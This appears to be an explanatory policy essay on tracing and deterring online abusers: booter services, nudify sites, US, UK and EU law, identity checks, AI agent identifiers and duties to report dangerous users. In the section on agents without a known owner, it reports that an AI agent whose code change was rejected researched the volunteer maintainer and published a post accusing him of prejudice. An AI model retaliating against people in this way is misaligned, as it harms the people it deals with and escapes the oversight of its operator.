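Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a game player's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. They resemble nudify sites in that a month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, customers need little technical skill, and some vendors resell other vendors' services. Researchers can estimate the total number of attacks by running decoy servers that booters try to use. Fake nudes are harder to count because users don't have to publish them.

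*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) analysed attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two later waves of police action, the last two in the table.

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
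| UK police warn users through search adverts, December 2017 to June 2018 | Growth stops in the UK but not in the US | 7 to 8 months |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter, and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
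| Police seize 49 domains and arrest seven people, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 more domains, May 2023 | No clear effect | None |

Court cases come closest to testing identification by itself, because other operators learn from a sentencing that the police have found one of them. Collier and colleagues conclude that these cases have no consistent effect. The falls after the two sentencings in the table varied widely between countries, and other events may have contributed to the 40 per cent fall. There was no significant fall when a British court sentenced the teenager behind another booter, Titaniumstresser, to two years in April 2017.

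Domain seizures had a more consistent effect, but police can seize a domain without knowing who runs the site. Some of the fall in attacks was probably because customers couldn't find a working booter, rather than because operators feared arrest.

The timing makes some of these effects uncertain. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell below the usual trend, then matched them to events. In the 13 weeks after the forum closed its booter section, police also made 34 arrests in an operation against users in 13 countries, so the closure may not explain the whole drop. The December 2022 seizures came just before Christmas, when attacks often fall anyway. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound.

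### What operators and users expect

In 2014, booter operators told researchers they weren't worried about the police. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest in later posts on a hacking forum, although the number of posts was small. After the 2022 seizures, one operator said the income was risky and more police action was coming. Suspected members of Storm-2139 also took the threat seriously and started blaming one another when Microsoft's lawsuit became public.

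Users took few precautions. The police redirected visitors from the seized domains to a warning page, and only about 2 per cent of visits came through a known proxy. None came through Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. They may not have expected anyone to trace them, but Vu and colleagues also point to a lack of technical skill.

The British search adverts told users that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues think this undermined a widespread belief that using a booter was harmless and practically legal. They doubt that it worked by making people calculate their chances of arrest. If they are right, the adverts could have worked even if police were no better at identifying users.

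The police also set up fake booters that showed a warning to people who registered. These sites received about 7,000 visits in two months. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* argues that users have a powerful reason to stay away if they worry that the next booter belongs to the police. Police could try the same with fake nudify sites, but the fake booters were mostly inactive after about a week.

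### Lost liberty and lost income

Identification does an operator much less harm if no court can reach them. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell by 24 per cent on American targets and 29 per cent on German ones, but there was no significant fall in Russia. Collier and colleagues say this might be expected given Russia's approach to extradition. OnlyFake's owner, whom Romania extradited, spent a year in jail.

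A vendor can also lose money without anyone learning their name. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017) reports that the booter vDOS earned more than $597,000 over two years and launched 915,000 attacks. Researchers posed as customers of vDOS and other booters to find the booters' PayPal accounts, which PayPal then seized, along with the balances. According to the researchers, as quoted by PYMNTS, vDOS's revenue peaked at more than $42,000 a month just before this effort began, in mid-2015, and fell to just over $20,000 in its last full month.

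Bitcoin did little to replace the lost sales. Collier and colleagues report that only 11 per cent of vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to it. *Undermining Cybercrime*, by Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, uses customer data up to July 2016, so the decline seems to have lasted about a year. That is much longer than the effects of the domain seizures lasted, but the decline was in one vendor's income, and some of its customers may have moved to other booters.

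vDOS stayed open despite the payment ban and was probably still profitable when Israeli police arrested two men in September 2016, hours after a journalist published details from its leaked customer database.

Payment companies could probably reduce nudify vendors' income in the same way, and would need to identify only the account, not the person behind it. But many of these vendors already use cryptocurrency. ISD also found that some sites, and most Telegram bots that make fake nudes, accept Telegram Stars, a currency that customers can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. A ban by card companies and PayPal alone would miss those payments.

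### Vendors who return and vendors who replace them

In December 2022, police seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those operating. Twenty-three never returned. The other 25 came back under new domains, half of them within 19 hours, but they attracted 80 to 90 per cent less traffic than before.

The seizures therefore damaged most of the vendors they targeted, but attacks returned to their previous level within about six weeks. Two major booters, which together reported more than half of all attacks, had survived, and new small ones had opened. By contrast, the 2018 seizures closed two of the three biggest booters, and the third ended up with about 60 per cent of the market.

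### ClothOff after lawsuits and exposure

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued ClothOff and other nudify services. The ClothOff whistleblower later told *Der Spiegel* that the operators seemed "unimpressed by the lawsuit", according to *Nudify app's plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show*. By then, journalists had published the names of several people they linked to the service.

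ClothOff's main domain received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025, according to Indicator. Visits to ten of the top nudify sites rose only 4 per cent in six months, to more than 10 million, so ClothOff seems to have grown much faster than its competitors.

ClothOff's growth is strong evidence that the lawsuit and the articles didn't put it out of business, but weaker evidence that they had no effect, since it might have grown even faster without them. Some of the growth may also have come from visitors who had previously used ClothOff's other domains or services it had bought.

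The 2026 figures describe a large market but don't show whether it is growing. ISD's total of more than 40 million monthly visitors covers 181 sites, the busiest of which received 9 million. An earlier ISD study, reported by 404 Media, found 21 million monthly visits to 31 sites. The two studies used different samples, and one person can make several visits.

Publicity didn't stop the advertising either. Indicator and ISD published reports in June and October 2025 that mentioned a network of X accounts promoting one nudify service. The network was still active in February 2026, according to *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* (2026), Patane's report for the research company Graphika. The network had used about 45,000 accounts, most of them probably automated, to publish more than 74,000 posts. Patane also found that vendors had replaced explicit words such as "undress" in their social media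 adverts with vaguer ones to avoid moderation.

Companies can restrict access without identifying a vendor. ISD easily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but the same searches found none in June. Such restrictions probably make the apps harder for new users to find, though they may do less to stop people who already know where to go. More than half of visits to the ten busiest nudify websites came from people who went there directly, compared with a quarter from search engines.

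### The people who never started

Known cases are a poor guide to deterrence because they don't include people who decided not to break the law. Suppose 1,000 people consider opening a nudify site and fear of identification stops 800. Journalists would find the 200 sites that opened. They would also find 200 if only 200 people had considered opening one and none had been deterred.

We therefore can't tell from ClothOff's survival how many potential competitors stayed away. Researchers need to measure total abuse and compare places where enforcement changed with similar places where it didn't. The British adverts allowed such a comparison. Collier and colleagues indexed attacks in the UK and the US to 100 in June 2016. The slope of the UK trend fell from 3.2 during 2017 to about zero while the adverts ran. Over the same periods, the US slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8.

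This comparison reflects people who never started, because their absence lowers the total. It covers only one campaign, though, and Vu and colleagues say that later adverts in other European countries had mixed short-term effects.

The same problem affects the comparison between the two waves of seizures. All 11 booters that police seized in May 2023 came back, but nine of them had already returned after the first wave, so their operators had shown that a seizure wouldn't stop them. Their return is weak evidence of how a seizure would affect someone thinking of opening a first booter.

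A similar study of nudify sites could compare visits from Britain, which recently made it a crime to create such images, with visits from a country where the law hasn't changed. Researchers would have to allow for users who hide their location, but they wouldn't have to rely on cases that reached the courts or the press.

### Vendors, casual users and state-backed groups

Casual users are probably the easiest to deter. They gain little from a single image, and many have a job, a school place or friends to lose. Warning them also costs little, as the British adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. But ISD found that some people post fake nudes to humiliate or control the woman in the picture. They may value the image much more than a curious student does, and a warning that fake nudes cause harm might not discourage them.

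Most booters made very little money, which may help explain why nearly half of those in the first wave gave up. But a service with ClothOff's reported budget of about €3 million has more to lose by closing, and it can afford new domains, lawyers and advertising. Cutting its income may work better than naming its owners, unless they live where police will arrest them.

State-backed groups have less to fear from courts, because their own government is unlikely to hand them over. Other governments can retaliate with sanctions or cyberattacks, and the model of Baliga and colleagues is most relevant to this kind of response. It suggests directing extra retaliation at the groups that are easiest to deter, either because their attacks are easy to attribute or because they respond strongly to a small increase in risk. These may not be the most aggressive groups. A defender who concentrates only on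 Russia and China may encourage other attackers, and their activity then makes Russia and China less suspect when an attack occurs.

Naming companies may also do little to deter them if their own government is unlikely to punish them. Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot of distillation in February 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say Moonshot was doing it again in July.

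## Who can be held responsible

Naming vendors doesn't always stop them, and many can't be identified. But they depend on companies whose names are public, such as domain registries, advertising networks and app stores. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) counted more than 25,000 adverts for nudify tools on Meta's platforms in one year. A regulator could enforce a ban on such adverts against Meta without identifying any of the vendors.

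A court can imprison an operator or award damages against them only if they have been identified. Even when the operator is unknown, the law can impose duties on hosts and app stores, and a court can order a website seized.

### Website seizures in New Jersey and Manhattan

In June 2026, American authorities seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, two copies of a site that published fake pornography of famous women. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* calls this the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent.

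A privacy service hid the owner of both domains, but the government didn't need the owner's name. The United States District Court's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2026) directed Verisign, the American company that manages all .com addresses, to point the domains to government servers and lock them. An investigator only had to show probable cause that somebody had used the domains for the crime. Homeland Security investigators had interviewed a victim, and the site's operators stated in its terms that every celebrity picture was fake unless marked as real. They also invited upset celebrities to get in touch, which suggested that they hadn't asked for consent first.

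The seizure is provisional. The government relied on a part of the Act that makes a *convicted* person forfeit property used in the crime, so on that basis it still needs a defendant to keep the domains permanently.

Investigators were looking for the operators at the same time. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France, and French police arrested a man in Nice on 10 June. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that investigators accuse him of being an administrator of the site. They also found about 200,000 user accounts, which may help identify people who uploaded fakes, but many account holders may only have looked at them.

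Manhattan prosecutors seized more sites but made less public progress towards naming anyone. On 14 September 2026 they announced that they had taken 12 domains used to sell fake sexual videos of about 1,200 people (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that the case began with one woman's complaint and that prosecutors had charged nobody. The district attorney, Alvin Bragg, declined to say whether charges would follow, but said he wanted to target "the infrastructure of crime", starting with the people who host the content.

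One complaint therefore helped about 1,200 people, most of whom would have struggled to find the operators on their own. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports Bragg as saying that his office can act against any site accessible from Manhattan. Prosecuting a foreign vendor would be harder, because the New York offence carries at most a year in jail and many extradition treaties cover only crimes with a longer maximum sentence.

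Seized sites can also return. More than half of the booters whose domains police seized in December 2022 came back under new domains, though with far fewer visitors. Bragg's office says it will watch for the 12 sites reappearing under other names.

An owner who thinks a seizure is wrong can challenge it, but has to come forward to do so. An owner who fears prosecution is unlikely to take that risk, so a judge may never hear the owner's side.

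### What American, British and EU law require

| Rule | Who has to comply | What it requires or bans | Whose identity the authorities need |
|---|---|---|---|
| US publication offence | Anyone who posts images | Bans publishing fake sexual images of an identifiable adult without consent | The person who posted the image |
| US removal duty | Platforms that host users' content | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request | The platform |
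| UK creation offence | Users | Bans making or requesting fake intimate images of an adult without consent | The user |
| UK tools offence | Vendors, resellers and programmers | Bans making, adapting, supplying or offering nudify tools | The vendor, reseller or programmer |
| UK removal duty | Online platforms | Removal within 48 hours of notification, and steps to prevent new uploads | The platform |
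| EU ban on nudify systems | Companies that provide AI systems, and some of those that use them | Bans supplying or deliberately using AI to make such images | The provider or user |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Assessing and reducing risks, including the spread of illegal apps | The platform or search engine |

The American offence applies only if the image isn't a matter of public concern and publishing it causes harm or is meant to. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) gives the maximum sentence as two years. The first person convicted under the Act received 15 years in September, but Cole reports that the case also involved child abuse images and threats of violence, so most of that sentence was probably for other crimes.

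The Act also covers threats to publish, but it doesn't make creating an image a crime. If one student made Elena's image and another posted it, only the second would clearly have committed the publication offence. A nudify vendor that sends an image privately to its customer may not have published it either.

The removal duty is more useful to a victim who doesn't know whom to blame. If the Act covered the message board, Elena would have to show where the image was and state that she hadn't consented, but she wouldn't have to identify who posted it. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, began enforcing this duty in May 2026, according to Hoodline's *Newark feds snatch deepfake porn domains in overseas bust* (2026). The main objection is that 48 hours leaves little time to check a request and the Act doesn't require the platform to hear from the person who posted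 the image, so someone could use a false request to remove a lawful image.

British law applies earlier, when the image is made. The offence of creating or requesting one came into force in February 2026, after the Grok scandal, as Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) explains. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, adds the offence of making or supplying the tools. According to *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the tool was made or supplied for generating such images. A vendor therefore can't avoid liability just by putting "for entertainment only" on its website. The Home Office published guidance for police in October, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

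Prosecutors can't bring a case for these offences without a suspect, but the Act allows time for slow investigations. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, they can prosecute some intimate image offences up to three years after the offence, as long as they bring the case within six months of having enough evidence. Courts can order offenders to delete images, but only after a conviction.

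MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that platforms must remove content within 48 hours and that technology executives face new liability risks. In September, Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

The EU ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company breaks the law if it supplies a system intended for making sexual images of real people without their consent. It can also break the law with a system intended for something else, if:

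- the system's design makes such images a foreseeable outcome that users can reproduce without significant technical changes; and
- the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them.

The second route could cover a general chatbot with weak filters, but the British test would be harder to apply to one because people use most chatbots for other things. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes that the British government can instead extend existing platform duties to AI services.

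Users break the EU ban only if they make the images on purpose, according to the explanatory text in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The AI Act's rules for users also generally exclude purely personal activity, so the student who made Elena's image would probably be held responsible under national criminal law instead.

For most companies, the maximum fine for a violation is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But an authority has to find a vendor to collect the fine. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudify sites were still accessible on the ban's first day. The ten had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The site that was no longer accessible was governed by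 Estonian law. One day is too short to judge the ban, but vendors with legal ties to the EU may well be the first to leave.

The Commission also approached companies it could easily find. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* says the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudify apps. It had taken a similar approach to X. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* (2026) says European authorities opened investigations into X almost immediately after the Grok scandal. The authorities could do this without first identifying the users.

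None of the rules in the table specifically targets payment companies, but card networks impose duties by contract. Since 2021, Mastercard has required banks to ensure that sellers of adult content verify the age and identity of everyone depicted. A nudify vendor could hardly meet that requirement, regardless of who owns it.

Downloadable models are harder to regulate. The Next Web argues that bans aimed at apps miss models on Hugging Face, where AI Forensics found that only 3 per cent of the hosted tools it audited moderated their output. The article describes the practical problem well but overstates the legal gap. The EU ban can cover a hosted tool with no reasonable safeguards, and the British offence covers "information in electronic form", which could include a model's weights. Neither law can remove copies that people have already downloaded.

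### Identity checks and longer logs

Governments could make operators easier to find by requiring AI companies to check every customer's identity and keep records longer. The strongest argument for this is that it would help victims. Unless Elena knows who made the image of her, she can't sue him, ask a court to keep him away from her, or tell whether he sits next to her in class. Banks already check their customers, and an AI company could do the same without publishing anyone's name. Some users might also behave better if they knew the company could identify them.

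Keeping logs longer would help victims who discover an image late. If half of victims discover the image within 30 days and 90 per cent within a year, keeping logs for a year instead of 30 days would raise the share of cases with surviving records from 50 to 90 per cent. It would also mean storing about 12 times as many conversations.

The strongest argument against verifying users' names is that it would connect them to everything they ask chatbots about, including illnesses, debts, abusive partners and their doubts about a government. The US Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), partly because speakers may fear retaliation. In 2014, the EU's highest court struck down a law that made phone and internet companies keep everyone's connection records for six months to two years.

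Identity records can leak, too. In 2025, the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. In 2011, hackers stole data on about 35 million users of two South Korean websites. At the time, South Korea required large websites to verify the identities of commenters, but its Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, finding no meaningful fall in illegal posts.

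The benefit also depends on how many abusers the checks would reach. Suppose a company has ten million users, of whom 1,000 make abusive images. If the company checks every user's identity, 40 per cent of the abusers switch to downloadable models, and 20 per cent of the remaining abusers use false documents or other people's accounts. The company could identify 480 abusers (1,000 × 0.6 × 0.8), after collecting documents from nearly ten million innocent people.

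The company could instead check only accounts that show signs of abuse. If its warning system catches 80 per cent of those 600 remaining abusers and flags 1 per cent of innocent users, the company could identify 384 abusers while checking about 100,000 innocent people. It would identify four-fifths as many abusers as it would by checking everyone, while checking 99 per cent fewer innocent people.

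For nudify tools, even 480 is probably too optimistic, since most are built on downloadable models. OnlyFake's fake documents passed a cryptocurrency exchange's checks, and criminals have taken over sessions that victims had verified with genuine documents. Checking every ordinary chatbot user therefore seems hard to justify. Checks make more sense for customers who resell access or send requests on behalf of thousands of others, because each check can help to trace many people.

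Checks on website owners would be better aimed at vendors. EU cybersecurity rules already require domain registries and registrars to collect accurate ownership details, verify them and give them to people with a lawful reason to ask. The names don't have to be public. A company could similarly limit its own logs by keeping a fingerprint of each image and the account number for a year, but deleting the conversation after 30 days. It could then comply with Elena's court order without keeping everyone's conversations for the full year.

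### AI agents without a known owner

An AI agent can publicly harm someone even when nobody knows who runs it. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular free tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires that a human understand any new code. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

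GitHub, where the incident began, holds whoever sets up an automated account responsible for what the account does. But GitHub asks that person for little more than a valid email address, so Shambaugh knew the agent's name but not its owner's.

Several days later, the apparent operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reports that this person described the agent as an experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before publication. The agent had used models from several companies, so none of them had a full record. The denial may be true, but someone who had ordered the attack would also have good reason to deny it. Either way, the operator had set up the agent and could have switched it off.

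*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system its own identifier, like an aircraft's, with information attached about whom to contact if that copy malfunctions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses linking an agent's actions to a person or company with a legal identity.

In Shambaugh's case, this could have worked as follows. The operator gives a name to an organisation that issues identifiers, and the agent presents a signed identifier when it opens a GitHub account. GitHub can check the signature without learning the name. After the post appears, Shambaugh asks the issuer to contact the operator or suspend the identifier. If he wants to sue, he asks a court to order the issuer to reveal the name.

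GitHub could turn away agents without identifiers only if it could recognise them, which is difficult when an agent passes itself off as a person. If GitHub can't recognise them, it would have to ask human users to prove that they are human, which brings back some of the privacy problems of identity checks. Tracing a stolen identifier would also lead to an innocent owner.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where agents can have large effects, such as by making payments or contacting real people. Payments are a promising place to start because banks and payment companies already know their customers. An agent that only writes blog posts would be much easier to run without an identifier.

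### Reporting dangerous users to the police

Sometimes a company knows about a worrying account before anyone is hurt. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an 18-year-old attacker's ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. On 10 February 2026, the attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some wanted to tell the police. OpenAI decided the account didn't meet its threshold for reporting, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and contacted the police only after the attack. It later said the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI also loosened its rules for reporting users and said it would have reported the first account under the new rules.

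Canadian and American privacy laws generally allow a company to warn the police about a threat to life but don't require it to. The EU's Digital Services Act does require hosting services to report information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life, though it is unclear whether this covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

People who want a legal duty can point out that the company may be the only one with the evidence, and that it has commercial reasons not to be known for reporting its customers. They can also cite a precedent from medicine, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens.

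The main argument against a broad duty to report is the number of harmless people it would affect. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and five of the owners later attack someone. If the company reported every owner, 9,995 of the reports would concern people who were never going to attack anyone. Some would be novelists, and others would be people in distress, for whom a visit from an armed officer could be dangerous. If the reports led other people to stop confiding in chatbots, the company would also lose some warnings of violence.

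Reporting all 10,000 is worthwhile under the formula for weighing errors if missing an attacker does at least 1,999 times as much harm as reporting a harmless user. That may well be true of a mass shooting, but the 1,999 figure assumes that a report always prevents the attack. If a report prevents it one time in ten, the ratio has to be about 20,000.

It isn't clear what a report would have achieved in Tumbler Ridge. Police had already visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns and had once removed guns, which were later returned. A report might have added little to what they knew, or it might have been a second, independent warning that made them look again.

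A narrower duty to report could cover conversations that mention a specific target, a plan or access to weapons, and require a trained person to review them before the company reports them. Each report to the police should say that the company has identified an account, not necessarily the person who wrote the messages. Companies could also publish how many reports they make and how many the police consider useful. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold for reporting is too high or too low.

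### Independent review of accusations

When a company publicly accuses a competitor, it often doesn't give its evidence to anyone who can investigate, as it would when reporting a user to the police. Proposals for checking such accusations come mostly from research on state cyberattacks, and they differ on who should see the evidence.

Eichensehr wants accusers to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check their claims. She would add investigators to the present system, perhaps including an international body, but wouldn't give any one body a monopoly. Her approach makes it harder for a single government or company to control the result, but it works less well for AI companies, whose best evidence is often in customers' private requests.

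In 2016, Microsoft proposed an international body of experts from governments and companies, partly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Governments could contribute secret intelligence, but they might also protect their allies or themselves. The RAND report *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes a consortium of researchers and technology companies that excludes governments. It would be more independent of states but would have no power to demand records.

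It would also need different members to judge a dispute between AI companies. If OpenAI and Google helped review Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot, two of Moonshot's competitors would be judging the case. A better panel would be made up of outside specialists who could inspect the logs in confidence. They could check how many accounts the identifying metadata covers, test whether a reseller could explain the other accounts, and ask Moonshot to respond to the main points. The panel could then publish its conclusion and error estimates without releasing any prompts.

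The panel would also need protection from whoever appoints it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts who examined major hacking incidents, relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. An AI company could likewise submit only its strongest cases or stop cooperating after an unwelcome finding. A contract that let the panel choose cases at random and publish without the company's approval would reduce both problems.

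Review takes time, so it makes little sense to require it before a company closes an account or warns others about an attack in progress. Requiring it is easier to justify before a company publishes details that could identify someone, such as Anthropic's description of two students in Changsha. Anthropic could have banned their accounts immediately and had a panel check the evidence before describing them in public.
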